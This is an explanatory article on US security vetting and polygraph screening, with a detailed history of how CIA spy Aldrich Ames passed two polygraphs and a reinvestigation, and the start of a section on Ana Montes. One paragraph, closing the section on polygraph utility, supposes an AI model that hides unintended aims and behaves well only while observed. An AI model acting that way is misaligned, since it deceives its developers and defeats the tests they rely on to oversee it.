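# Polygraph and security vetting failures against trusted insiders

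## How governments vet people who hold secrets

Security vetting is how a government decides whom to trust with secret information and later checks whether they can still be trusted. In the United States, it relies mainly on a background investigation. Intelligence agencies and some law enforcement agencies also use a polygraph examination, or lie detector test. Both methods can miss spies. Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while spying, and scientists have argued for decades over whether the polygraph can detect spies at all.

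### The clearance and the investigation behind it

A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. To see any of it, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a primer for members of Congress. Clearances come at three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, based on how much harm a leak would do. Information about intelligence sources and methods falls into a further category with stricter standards for access. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019, almost 1.4 million of them at the top secret level.

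To apply for a clearance, a person needs an agency to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and an investigator checks the answers against records and interviews. An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency then makes the decision, not the investigator, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research institute RAND. In a top secret case, the investigator also interviews the applicant. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Ready to Serve* warns prospective appointees that the investigator may raise matters that were not on the form.

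The adjudicator applies 13 guidelines, which include allegiance, foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Debt matters because a person short of money is easier to influence. Foreign relatives or property matter because they may divide someone's loyalties or give another government leverage over them. Very little disqualifies an applicant automatically. Adjudicators ask how serious the problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the applicant has dealt with it. Most of this is evidence of vulnerability rather than disloyalty, which investigators can't look up in records as they can a bankruptcy or an arrest.

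Agencies repeat background checks because people who were loyal when hired may not stay so. They may run into debt, form new attachments or acquire grievances. An executive order cited by the Congressional Research Service requires that government workers "are and continue to be" loyal and trustworthy. Agencies traditionally reinvestigated holders of a top secret clearance at least once every five years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations, though the CIA investigates its own people. DCSA has been replacing the five-year cycle with continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert it when something changes. Clearance holders are also expected to report changes in their own circumstances, according to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*. This is less useful for catching spies, who have a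 motive to hide such changes.

### A polygraph session

Walsh and colleagues note that most agencies do not use the polygraph for vetting. Those that use it hope to learn what the records leave out. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Academies committee's review of the science, describes how screening sessions were run at the time by the US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

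A session begins with the pretest interview, in which the examiner obtains the examinee's consent, explains the instrument and goes through every question in advance. This stage takes from half an hour to two hours or more, depending on the technique. It is meant partly to make sure that both people understand a phrase like "unauthorized contact" in the same way, and partly to persuade the examinee that the machine works. In some formats the examiner runs a "stimulation test", in which the examinee picks a playing card and then, while connected to the machine, denies having picked each card in turn. The examiner then identifies the lie. According to the National Research Council, these demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the examinee.

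The examiner next placed one flexible tube around the chest and another around the abdomen to record breathing, put two metal plates on the fingers to record changes in the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweating), and wrapped a blood pressure cuff around the upper arm. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* states that the machine records only bodily changes, and an examiner infers deception from them. The theory behind the inference is that lying, or the fear of getting caught, arouses a person, and that this arousal shows in the body.

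The examinee then answered a series of questions with a yes or no. Each run through the questions took four to seven minutes, and a session could contain several, with the cuff deflated between runs.

To score the test, the examiner compares reactions to the "relevant" questions, which concern the matter at issue, with reactions to other questions. Under the usual numerical system, the examiner scores each comparison on each bodily measure from −3 to +3, adds up the scores and compares the total with cutoffs fixed beforehand. The Energy Department's examiners reported one of three opinions: "significant response", "no significant response" or "no opinion". A colleague, a supervisor and a quality control examiner also reviewed the charts. A session that raised no issues lasted about two and a half hours.

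When a chart shows a strong reaction, the examiner tells the examinee that one topic seems to be causing a problem and asks why. If the examinee misunderstood the question, the examiner explains it and asks it again on a new chart. If no explanation satisfies the examiner, he or she interviews the examinee further and often runs more tests on that single issue. The outcome therefore depends on conversation as well as measurements, and the National Research Council considered it misleading to describe the examination as purely physiological. An examiner who comes to like or dislike someone during the interview carries that impression into reading the chart.

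### Question formats

The oldest polygraph format is the relevant-irrelevant test. The examiner mixes relevant questions with neutral ones, such as "Is today Monday?", and treats a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of lying. But an innocent person may well find a question about a bank robbery more alarming than one about the day of the week. Examiners choose the questions and read the charts without a standard procedure, which led the National Research Council to call the format unsuitable for scientific evaluation. The National Security Agency was still screening people with it in 2003.

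In a comparison-question test, the examiner asks relevant questions about serious matters like espionage, and comparison questions about common misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" In the probable-lie version, the examiner steers the examinee towards answering no to the comparison questions, on the assumption that for most people the answer is untrue. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the examinee to lie. The Energy Department's standard screening test, the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, used directed lies. In either version, truthful people should react more to the comparison questions, and people who are lying about the serious matter should react more to the relevant ones. The method depends on a guess about what people fear. A loyal employee terrified of a false accusation may react most to the word "espionage", while a calm spy may not react to it much.

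The concealed-information test, also called the guilty knowledge test, is designed to detect recognition rather than worry. After a burglary, the examiner might ask whether the thief came in through the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. The burglar should react most strongly to the correct answer, while someone who doesn't know it should react about equally to all five. That person has about a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the correct answer, and about a one in 125 chance of doing so on all of three such questions.

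That logic works only if the examiner already knows the right answer and investigators have kept the details from the public. An agency that wants to know whether any of its thousands of employees has ever spied cannot meet either condition, because it has no known break-in or missing file from which to build the options. The format is therefore of no use in ordinary screening. The National Research Council allowed one partial exception, for cases where investigators suspect a group of people of belonging to a known terrorist organisation. They could then ask about names and places that only members would recognise.

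### Screening and specific-incident tests

The same obstacle distinguishes the two main uses of the polygraph. In a specific-incident test, the examiner asks about one known event: "Did you plant the bomb that exploded at location X on June 12?" The question has a single meaning, and the suspect knows whether their answer is true.

Polygraph screening does not investigate a specific known event, so its questions are general. A typical one is "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?" One employee hears this and remembers carrying an improperly wrapped classified report on a one-minute trip outside the secure area. A colleague did the same thing but has never thought about it since. Both answer no, but only the first reacts. Some analysts have also argued that a relevant question this general hardly differs from a comparison question, which would give the examiner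 less contrast to score.

Screening job applicants is even harder. The agency wants to know what an applicant will do, but the examiner can only ask about past conduct, usually of a different kind. The agency therefore has to assume that someone who lies about past drug use, for example, is more likely to betray secrets later. The National Research Council found no plausible theory in the polygraph literature to support that assumption, and no appropriate evidence for it. Nearly all research on polygraph accuracy concerns specific incidents, so its results cannot be applied to screening without further justification.

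### How researchers judge a test

Medicine and lie detection use the same terms for a test's errors. The National Research Council illustrates them with the pressure test that opticians use to look for glaucoma, an eye disease. High pressure suggests disease, but the readings of healthy and diseased eyes overlap, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a result counts as suspicious. In its example, a threshold of 20 detects 90 percent of the people who have glaucoma, and that share is the test's sensitivity. The other 10 percent are false negatives, people who have the disease but pass the test. The same threshold also flags half of all healthy people, who are false positives. A higher threshold would clear many of them but miss more people with glaucoma. In a polygraph test, a false positive is an honest answer marked as deceptive, and a false negative is a lie that goes undetected.

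How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of the tested group that has the condition. If 10 patients in 100 have glaucoma, the test flags 9 of them along with 45 healthy people, so most flagged patients are well. If 50 in 100 have it, the same test flags 45 of them and 25 healthy people, so most flagged patients are ill. Spies are presumably very rare among employees who already hold clearances, which makes screening those employees much harder than testing suspects in a crime.

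Since sensitivity moves with the threshold, researchers also want a measure that does not. The accuracy index, written A (or AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one:

$$A = P(\text{score of a deceptive case} > \text{score of a truthful case})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. The index equals the area under a curve that plots the share of liars flagged against the share of truthful people flagged, as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. An A of 0.8 does not mean that the test is right 80 percent of the time. On the example curve that the National Research Council draws for a test of that accuracy, each threshold gives a different mix of errors:

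| Threshold | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 50% | 12% |
| Balanced | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| "Suspicious" | 88% | 50% |

The percentage of correct results is a poor measure of polygraph accuracy. Where spies are rare, an examiner who passed everyone would be right almost every time. Examiners can also raise their percentage by calling difficult charts inconclusive and not counting them. In nine sets of screening data from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of these "no opinion" results ranged from zero to 50 percent.

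All these measures require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. Laboratory experimenters have it because they told some volunteers to commit a mock theft. An agency screening its employees often lacks it, and may not even have settled what counts as a lie. Of the first 2,000 people in the Energy Department's programme, 85 produced a "significant response" that required further testing, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions. If the programme was looking for spies, those were 85 false positives (assuming none of the 85 was hiding something worse). Some officials counted them as successes. But committee members had often heard that almost everyone with a clearance has committed some minor infraction. If so, the people who passed might have made just as many admissions under equally hard questioning.

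Part of the confusion is between validity, which is whether a test measures deception, and utility, which is whether using it does some good, by deterring people or prompting admissions. A test can have utility without validity, much as a fake alarm sticker on a window may put off a burglar. In one experiment, researchers gave students advance information about a classroom test and later asked whether they had received any. Of 20 students wired to a sham lie detector, 13 admitted it, compared with 1 of 20 questioned without the device. Belief in the real polygraph may deter people in the same way, although the National Research Council found no direct research on this and relied on anecdotes. In one of them, Soviet handlers told John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, to turn down any promotion that would require a polygraph. This kind of utility lasts only while people believe the test works,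 and a trained spy who knows its limits may not believe that.

A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence. Could any test, whether by questioning an AI model or taking measurements inside it, show that the model is not concealing aims its developers did not intend? A capable model may behave well in every trial because it has the intended aims, or because it has other aims and conceals them while it is observed. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases, just as a careful spy's daily work looks like a loyal colleague's.

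## How Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs and a reinvestigation

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and spied for Moscow for almost nine of them. During that time he passed two polygraph tests and a background reinvestigation. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which draws heavily on a separate investigation by the CIA Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. The Inspector General's office also issued an unclassified abstract of its findings. The two reports give mostly the same facts but differ on how much the polygraph was to blame. Both came out after Ames had pleaded guilty, when investigators already knew which clues had mattered.

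### A career without a reprimand

Ames joined the CIA full time in 1962 as a clerk-typist in the directorate where his father worked. He passed his entrance polygraph, during which he admitted that he and a friend had got drunk and "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle. He later trained to recruit and manage foreign sources as an operations officer, although the agency's psychological assessment had placed him at the low end of the range for that work.

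His record was uneven from then on. After his first posting, in Ankara, his superiors thought him unsuited to field work. From 1976 to 1981 he did much better in New York, where he handled two important Soviet sources and earned the best appraisals of his career. In Mexico City and later in Rome, where his job was to find new sources, he found few and drank heavily. Security staff had already had to help him home from a Christmas party in 1973. After a traffic accident in Mexico City, he was too drunk to answer the police. In Rome he passed out in the street after an embassy reception and woke up in hospital.

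Ames was also careless with secrets. On his way to meet a Soviet source in New York, he left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train. He also left top secret communications equipment unsecured in his office. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he never received an official reprimand in his 31 years at the CIA. But the CIA Inspector General found one official security violation, dated 2 July 1985, for leaving his office safe open overnight. Less than three weeks earlier, he had carried five to seven pounds of secret cables out of headquarters in plastic bags and given them to the KGB, the Soviet security service.

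Although many people knew part of this history, hardly anyone knew all of it. The Office of Security, which ran the CIA's background checks and polygraphs, kept memos about two drunken Christmas parties in Ames's security file, but his supervisors apparently never heard of them. His supervisor in Mexico City asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse, which led to a single counselling session, but his next managers did not know about the request. A routine background investigation in February 1983 described him as a social drinker who could become a bit enthusiastic. That September he took charge of counterintelligence for Soviet operations, looking for signs that the KGB had discovered or planted the CIA's sources. The job gave him access to the identities of nearly all the Soviet intelligence officers working for the agency.

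In 1984 Ames told the CIA that he planned to marry Rosario Casas Dupuy, a Colombian diplomat it had been paying as a source. She passed a polygraph test. Investigators interviewed five of her friends and associates, some of whom said her family was prominent and wealthy, but nobody checked the family's finances in Colombia. Counterintelligence staff recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive post because of the marriage, but his managers left him where he was. Ames later used her family's supposed wealth as his cover story.

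Ames said afterwards that debt had driven him to spy. He was paying for a divorce and running up loans and credit card bills, though he admitted that his was "not a truly desperate situation". On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet Embassy in Washington and handed over an envelope asking for $50,000. He could go there without arousing suspicion because the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had approved his meetings with Soviet diplomats to assess them as possible recruits. By his own account, he meant to sell some nearly worthless information once and then stop. But on 13 June, after the KGB had paid him, he gave it documents identifying more than ten of the most important Soviet sources of the CIA and the FBI. The Senate committee reported that ten agents were executed as a result of the wider losses.

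### The test of 2 May 1986

When Ames started spying in April 1985, he had not taken a polygraph since 1976. The Office of Security had fallen behind on repeat tests, and many officers had gone well past the intended five years without one. Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known that a test was coming the next year. That is some evidence that polygraphs deter spying, but it is a convicted spy's guess about what he would have done. After 1986 he knew about the five-yearly tests, and he kept spying.

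Ames took the test as a routine step before his posting to Rome. He recalled being "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he heard about it. The examiner asked about unauthorised contacts with foreign intelligence services, unauthorised disclosure of classified information, and financial irresponsibility. Ames reacted consistently to one topic, whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him (asked him to work for it). The examiner apparently saw no reaction to the other counterintelligence questions.

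The examiner asked him about the reaction, and Ames said that he was sensitive about pitches because the Soviets were out there somewhere and his colleagues worried about them. When the examiner ran another series of questions on the topic, Ames added that he had helped to pitch potential sources himself, that a recent defector might have given his name to the Soviets, and that he was afraid someone might pitch him in Rome. The examiner concluded that Ames had now voiced his worries. He repeated the questions on the machine, judged the answers truthful and described Ames as "bright [and] direct". The examiner's supervisors agreed with his assessment.

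All of those explanations were plausible. An officer who had spent years trying to recruit Soviets might well react to a question about recruitment, whether or not he was loyal. The question also didn't closely fit Ames's crime, because he had approached the KGB first. The examiner had to decide whether the reaction came from Ames's work or from guilt, and he had only Ames's word to go on.

The FBI reviewed the charts in June 1993. In its opinion, Ames had never resolved his reaction to the pitch question, and he had also shown significant deceptive responses to questions about disclosing classified material. His polygraph file contained no explanation of those responses and no record of further testing. The second finding is more damaging because Ames was disclosing classified material, and the CIA examiner had apparently seen no sign of deception on those questions. But the FBI was already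 investigating Ames intensively and searched his office that same month. A reviewer who expects to find a lie may read an ambiguous reaction as one. Only a reviewer who did not know whose charts they were could have settled whether the first examiner missed something obvious.

The committee's narrative says that Ames gave "consistently deceptive" responses about being pitched, but its conclusions call these responses a "slight reaction" when summarising the Inspector General's criticism of the examiner.

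Catching Ames that day would not have undone the worst of the damage, because he had named his most important victims nearly eleven months before and the Soviets had already arrested several of them. But it would have kept him out of Rome, where he ran a branch dealing with Soviet operations and carried classified documents out of the office in shopping bags. By May 1989 the KGB had paid him about $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 for him.

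### The wrong suspect

By the end of 1985 the CIA knew it was losing sources. It first blamed Edward Lee Howard, a former officer who had fled the country that September, but Howard had not known about many of the lost sources. Other possible explanations were that the KGB had broken into the agency's communications or that each operation had failed because of its own mistakes. In October 1986 the agency set up a task force of four to study the losses. Its members looked for patterns in the failed cases but did not draw up a formal list of the employees who had known about them.

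Until 1991 one junior investigator from the Office of Security handled all the leads about possible spies among CIA employees. In the spring of 1988 he took up the case of an officer in the Soviet–East European Division, the part of the agency that had suffered the losses. The officer had known about some of the lost cases. The officer had also long had trouble getting through routine polygraph tests and had made many damaging admissions during them, although none was about security as such. Then a colleague reported that the officer was spending more than a CIA salary could explain.

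The investigator confirmed the spending, and the officer showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and turned out to be unrelated to the losses, but the agency still removed the officer from sensitive operations.

Ames and the innocent officer had both known about lost cases, spent far beyond their salaries, and said that the money came from a spouse's family. The innocent officer had the worse polygraph record. An investigator could not have told from the charts or the spending alone which of them was the spy. The difference was that the innocent officer supplied documents proving where the money came from, which Ames could not have done honestly. The investigator had just seen one such story turn out to be true, which may have made Ames's easier to believe, though this is a guess.

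He was also investigating a separate report that the KGB might have a source in another CIA office. He reviewed 90 employees there and identified 10 suspects. At a meeting in October 1988, he complained that the office had so many "problem personalities" that nobody stood out. His complaint is a reason to doubt that heavy drinking or sloppy work should have given Ames away. The CIA Inspector General similarly concluded that drinking cannot predict espionage, because so many people drink too much and so few spy.

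### The tip about the money

Ames returned from Rome in July 1989 and bought a house in Arlington, Virginia, for $540,000 in cash, though he earned less than $70,000 a year. That November a CIA employee who knew the couple well told the Counterintelligence Center, the unit that had taken over the search, that Ames had left for Rome with little money and now seemed to have plenty. The employee knew about the lost sources, that Ames had had access to them, and that Rosario's family was not wealthy. The employee later passed on details about travel, landscaping and a new kitchen.

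The investigator began a routine financial inquiry. He found the house purchase in public records, but no mortgage. He also asked for records of large currency transactions, and in January 1990 the Treasury Department reported three: a cash deposit of about $13,000 in 1985, another of about $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira worth $22,107 when Ames came back from Rome. Ames usually kept his cash deposits below $10,000, the level at which banks had to report them, but these transactions exceeded it.

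The inquiry stopped when the investigator left that same month for a two-month training course and nobody took over his work. When he came back in March, his managers sent him overseas to interview a source about the other suspected leak. In June they sent him to Europe, where East German intelligence files were becoming available in Berlin. In August a defector said that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s, and investigators spent more than a year on that lead before judging it unreliable. In September 1990 the investigator returned briefly to Ames to run a credit check, which found nothing unusual.

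That autumn the team decided that Ames should have a background reinvestigation and a polygraph. They waited to give him the polygraph until 1991, when his next five-year test was due, hoping he would think it was routine and not be alarmed.

On 5 December 1990 the investigator set out his concerns in a memo to the Office of Security. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later published the memo. He described the house, the missing mortgage, a Jaguar worth about $49,500, the kitchen and the three transactions. He also offered innocent explanations. Ames's mother had died and might have left him money, his wife's family had good political connections in Colombia, and the deposits might have been loans from his credit union. He dated one of the deposits to October 1983, before Ames began to spy, but the committee's narrative puts the deposits in 1985 and 1986.

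In the memo, the investigator asked for speed because Ames now worked in the Counterintelligence Center, and his managers were running out of work for him that did not require more access to secrets. The investigator hoped to "get Ames through polygraph" before they had to give him that access. He requested the test because he suspected Ames, but he also expected the result to determine whether the agency could keep trusting him.

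The Office of Security checked the credit union first and learned that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards the Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. It did not ask any other bank for records, and its officials later said they had not known they had the legal power to. Ames received the reinvestigation forms in January 1991 and took until 4 March to return them.

### Two checks in April 1991

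The background investigator finished her work on 12 April. The CIA Inspector General praised it as thorough. Colleagues told her that Ames had come to the Counterintelligence Center "under a cloud", that his old division had not trusted him, and that he had routinely left his safe open. They also described his frequent contacts with Soviet and Eastern European officials in Rome. Several mentioned his spending, and one understood that he had paid cash for a house costing more than $500,000. One person thought his wife's side had money.

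One co-worker said he didn't think Ames was a spy but would not be surprised if it someday came out that he was. Asked to explain, he took the remark back, saying Ames had the wrong profile for a spy, although he did not trust Ames as a colleague. In its conclusions, the committee wrote that the co-worker "would not be surprised if Ames were a spy" and did not mention the retraction. This shorter version makes the warning sound much clearer than it was to the person who heard it.

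The security officer who assessed the file concluded that it had no counterintelligence implications. The investigator on the Ames case thought he had learned nothing new from it and did not follow up with any of the people interviewed. He later said that such follow-up interviews were unusual and might have alerted Ames.

Ames took his polygraph on the day the background investigation ended, and the examiner did not have its results. No rule required examiners to see them beforehand. The examiner and the polygraph supervisor knew there was some question about money, but neither recalled seeing the December memo or discussing its details. They ran a standard test, as the Counterintelligence Center wanted.

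Before the test began, Ames brought up his finances himself. He said most of his money came from his mother-in-law, and mentioned some Colombian property and a few small investments that had paid off well. During the test, the examiner asked whether he was concealing any financial difficulties from the agency. Ames said no and showed no sign of deception. He had little reason to, because the question is designed to find people who are short of money, and he had a great deal of it. His answer could not show where that money came from.

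Ames also did not react when the examiner asked whether he was working for a foreign intelligence service. But he reacted to a question about concealing contacts with foreign nationals, and was still reacting after several hours. Following normal practice, the examiner recorded the test as incomplete and told him to come back.

Ames returned four days later, on 16 April, six years to the day after he first approached the Soviet Embassy, and a different examiner tested him. He showed no deceptive response to any question, including the one about foreign contacts, and his responses overall were much weaker than before. The second examiner asked nothing more about money and passed him. The first examiner had left a note in the file saying that Ames was probably not a spy, but that the examiner was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

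The drop in his responses seems to have received too little attention. The score depends on comparing reactions, so an examiner can learn little from a person who hardly reacts to anything. Repeating the test after four days may have cleared up a misunderstanding or just given Ames time to get used to the question, and an examiner could not tell which from the charts alone.

Ames told the Inspector General's investigators that he had expected tougher questions than in 1986. He had prepared for them with a notarised letter that made the house look like a gift from his mother-in-law. He had told his title insurance agent that the money was an inheritance from his wife's family, and he had told friends that her uncle had bought the house to celebrate the birth of their son. An interviewer who compared these stories could have seen that they conflicted, but Ames said that nobody ever asked him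 where the money came from.

After both checks, the task force members thought Ames had "a clean bill of health", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The examiners had tested Ames without the background findings, and the investigator then largely ignored those findings because Ames had passed the test. Neither check established where his money came from, though that was the reason for ordering them.

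A third reassurance came in July 1991, when a CIA officer went to Bogotá to look into Rosario's family. On very limited information, he reported that they were well known and financially stable, and that they had once donated land worth several million dollars for a soccer field and sports arena. The committee later called this effort "shoddy and ineffective". The officer's report also contradicted what the original informant had been able to say since 1989. By the autumn of 1991 the investigators had put the inquiry into Ames on hold, and in September he returned to his old division to lead a study of the KGB.

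### What the bank records showed

The search that eventually caught Ames began in April 1991, the same month as his second polygraph. Two CIA officers told the FBI that they meant to revive the investigation, and the FBI sent two agents to join them. The four began by listing the 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases, then picked 29 for priority attention. Members of the unit admitted that this relied more on judgment than on science. Ames was high on several of their lists because he had known about the cases and nobody had explained his money, but some of the investigators suspected other people more.

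Investigators interviewed Ames that November, along with others on the list. They asked about office routine, such as how papers had circulated in 1985. Ames twice volunteered that he had received a security violation for leaving open a safe that held case histories and the combinations to other safes. He seems to have been offering an innocent explanation for the leak, but it made the investigators more suspicious of him.

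One of the CIA officers had begun building a detailed chronology of Ames's movements. A search of CIA computer records added to it Ames's reports of meetings in 1985 and 1986 with Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat he was supposed to be assessing. Chuvakhin was actually carrying documents and cash between Ames and the KGB. FBI field office records, which nobody checked until well into 1992, showed many more meetings than Ames had reported.

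In the spring of 1992 the unit decided to finish the financial inquiry begun in 1989. Letters to banks and credit card companies went out in June. The card companies' replies showed that the couple charged as much as $20,000 to $30,000 a month. In August a bank reported that hundreds of thousands of dollars had gone into Ames's accounts since 1985. Further inquiries found about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits, none of it from his salary.

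The investigators then compared the dates of the deposits with the dates of Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat, and many of them matched. Until then, according to the Inspector General's full report, his money could have come from his wife's family, or even from smuggling drugs or emeralds in Colombia. Gifts from a rich mother-in-law might explain a large bank balance, but they were very unlikely to explain deposits that repeatedly came just after his lunches with Chuvakhin. In October the unit learned that most of the wire transfers had come from an account Ames held at a Swiss bank.

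This was strong evidence, but it did not prove espionage. The FBI opened an intensive investigation in 1993, put Ames under electronic surveillance and searched his rubbish. In September it found a torn note about a secret meeting planned for Bogotá. According to the CIA Inspector General, officials at both agencies said they were not certain until then. Agents arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business.

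Thirty-three months passed between the informant's tip and the discovery that the dates matched. The Inspector General blamed a lack of investigators, which appeared to have delayed Ames's identification by at least two years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was harsher, pointing out that the information about deposits and meetings had been available since 1986, and that the legal authority the CIA used to get the bank records in 1992 had already existed in 1989.

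The criticism is much fairer for the years after the tip than for those before it. In 1986 nobody had singled Ames out, and the records of his meetings and deposits would have meant little to anyone not already looking at him. From November 1989 the agency had a named person, a cash purchase and an informant who could contradict his cover story. Ames was the only one of the 29 whose finances the unit examined in this way, because he was the only one whose finances had already raised questions. His case therefore shows how well bank records can confirm a suspicion, but not how many innocent officers would have looked suspicious if the unit had checked everyone.

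### Why the checks failed

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put much of the blame on the polygraph itself. Ames said he had used no drugs or special technique, and that the KGB had given him no training and had simply told him to relax. He tried to be cooperative and stay calm. He also knew from his work how the examinations went, which helped him avoid problems. The committee reasoned that if this was all it took to pass, better-prepared examiners would not be enough, and the CIA needed to rely on polygraph results much more cautiously. It called for a fundamental re-evaluation of the polygraph's place in the agency's security programme.

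However, the committee overstated how smoothly the tests had gone. It concluded that Ames passed "with relative ease" and could answer questions about unreported foreign contacts without showing deception, but its own narrative describes hours of unresolved reactions to that question and a second session to clear them up. In both years, he reacted to a question close to what he was hiding. But the innocent officer investigated in 1988 had done no better. Ames called the test "rolling the dice" and thought that he might have had problems even if he had been telling the truth. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but they show why a reaction was weak evidence of guilt.

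Several current and former CIA polygraph examiners told the Inspector General that both tests were invalid because Ames's examiners had been too friendly and had failed to create the right psychological atmosphere. Without a fear of detection, they argued, a liar's body may not produce the expected reactions. The Inspector General agreed that the 1986 examiner had been "too chummy". The theory fits the 1991 test fairly well, since Ames said that passing the first test had given him confidence. It fits the 1986 test less well, because he remembered being terrified beforehand, although a friendly examiner could have calmed him down.

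This explanation is hard to test as a general defence of the polygraph, because whenever a spy passes, someone can say afterwards that the examiner set the wrong mood. In 1986, the supervisors who reviewed Ames's result accepted it. A sterner examiner might also have frightened loyal employees into reacting, leaving the agency with more people like the innocent officer to investigate.

Workload and staffing problems also contributed to poor examinations. The repeat-testing programme was behind schedule for most of the period after 1986, and managers pressed examiners to complete tests. Many examiners took this to mean that quantity mattered more than quality. The Office of Security also lost experienced examiners because it preferred to promote generalists. These conditions would have made it tempting to accept a reasonable explanation and move on, but there is no record that either examiner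 in 1991 passed Ames for that reason.

The CIA Inspector General saw the main failure as offices not sharing what they knew. The abstract of the Inspector General's report describes weaknesses in the polygraph methods, but the Inspector General found it hard to conclude that the techniques themselves were inadequate. Both of the 1991 examiners said that the background findings and financial details could have significantly changed how they tested Ames. This is believable, because they could have asked about the house, the missing mortgage and the cash deposits, and compared his answers with records. But these questions would have helped mainly by giving investigators something to check, which they could have done without a polygraph.

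The lack of sharing was also partly deliberate, because the Counterintelligence Center kept the test routine so that Ames would not realise he was under suspicion. Ames later said that questions about his spending in a reinvestigation would not have alarmed him much, but the investigators had no way of knowing that. The lack of sharing also explains little about the 1986 polygraph, when there was no tip or financial inquiry to share. Even in 1991, the investigator who had written the December memo also saw the background report and knew the polygraph result, so he set the case aside despite having most of the relevant information.

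CIA officers may have found it hard to suspect one of their own. In 1986 a presidential advisory board reviewing the Howard case had already criticised the Soviet division for its inability to "think the unthinkable". The Senate committee traced this partly to a reaction against James Angleton, the agency's head of counterintelligence until 1974. Some officers had lost their jobs without adequate justification because of his relentless search for traitors. The committee also thought that once officers had been through training, a polygraph and an overseas tour, they became members of a club and nobody questioned their fitness again. If the committee was right, passing a polygraph helped to place an officer above suspicion long after the test.

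This explanation fits the early task force's choice to study cases rather than people, and the co-worker's decision to withdraw his remark because Ames had the wrong profile for a spy. But the agency did suspect the innocent officer in 1988, and it took away that person's sensitive work even after the money proved legitimate. The head of the Soviet division wanted Ames out, and other managers knew there were doubts about him, so his colleagues were not protecting a favourite. Managers dealt with the doubts by moving him from one office to another, where he often gained access to new secrets.

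The four explanations overlap, and the evidence for them differs between the two tests. In 1986 an examiner saw a reaction and accepted a story he could not check. In 1991 the agency had the means to check Ames's account, but it polygraphed him before using them. The Inspector General wrote that Ames's access, sudden wealth and poor work should, in combination, have made him stand out. They do in hindsight, but at the time investigators were also dealing with false leads planted by the KGB, a story that another CIA officer had probably made up, and many colleagues with problems of their own. Unlike the other signs, the wealth was a specific fact with an explanation that someone could have checked.

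The committee also proposed a rule for results like those of Ames's first session in 1991. If an employee with access to especially sensitive information keeps getting polygraph results that indicate deception but admits nothing, the agency should investigate further. If the doubts remain, it should be free to move the person to less sensitive work "without prejudice". This rule might have kept the inquiry into Ames open in April 1991 and kept him away from the Soviet division. But it would also have applied to honest employees who react badly to the polygraph, and the officer wrongly suspected in 1988 had already lost access to sensitive operations.

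## Other vetted spies and wrongly suspected employees

Like Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes, a Cuban agent inside the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), passed a polygraph and several background checks during her 16 years of spying. Harold Nicholson, a spy inside the CIA, did badly on his polygraphs, which helped lead investigators to him. The FBI never polygraphed Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. While he was still at work, the FBI spent years investigating a loyal CIA officer for Hanssen's spying.

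### Spies who passed

Montes was already working for Cuba when the DIA hired her as a Latin America analyst in 1985. A fellow graduate student had introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer in 1984. She thought American policy in Nicaragua was immoral and agreed at once to help. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba, and in June she applied to the DIA. She knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), did not polygraph applicants. The fullest public account of her vetting is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), released with many passages blacked out.

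The FBI had first investigated her in 1980, when she joined the Justice Department, and people who knew her called her loyal and very moral. They may well have been right, since the Cubans did not recruit her until four years later. The DIA's own background investigation, finished in June 1986, came closer to the truth. One official had suggested that her opposition to American policy made her disloyal. When an investigator asked about her loyalty, she replied that citizens had a right to criticise their government, which was true, and many loyal people shared her views. The investigation also raised doubts about her honesty, but officials could not agree whether these were a security problem or a personnel problem, and they took no formal action.

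During her next reinvestigation, in 1991, Montes volunteered that she had given a false date for past drug use on her application, and said the lie had bothered her ever since. A security reviewer noted that she tended to "twist the truth" and that her honesty was still some cause for concern. But the lie was six years old, so she kept her access. Admitting the lie may even have made her seem more honest about everything else. The following year she used a privacy law to request her own security file, photographed the investigators' reports and passed them to the Cubans.

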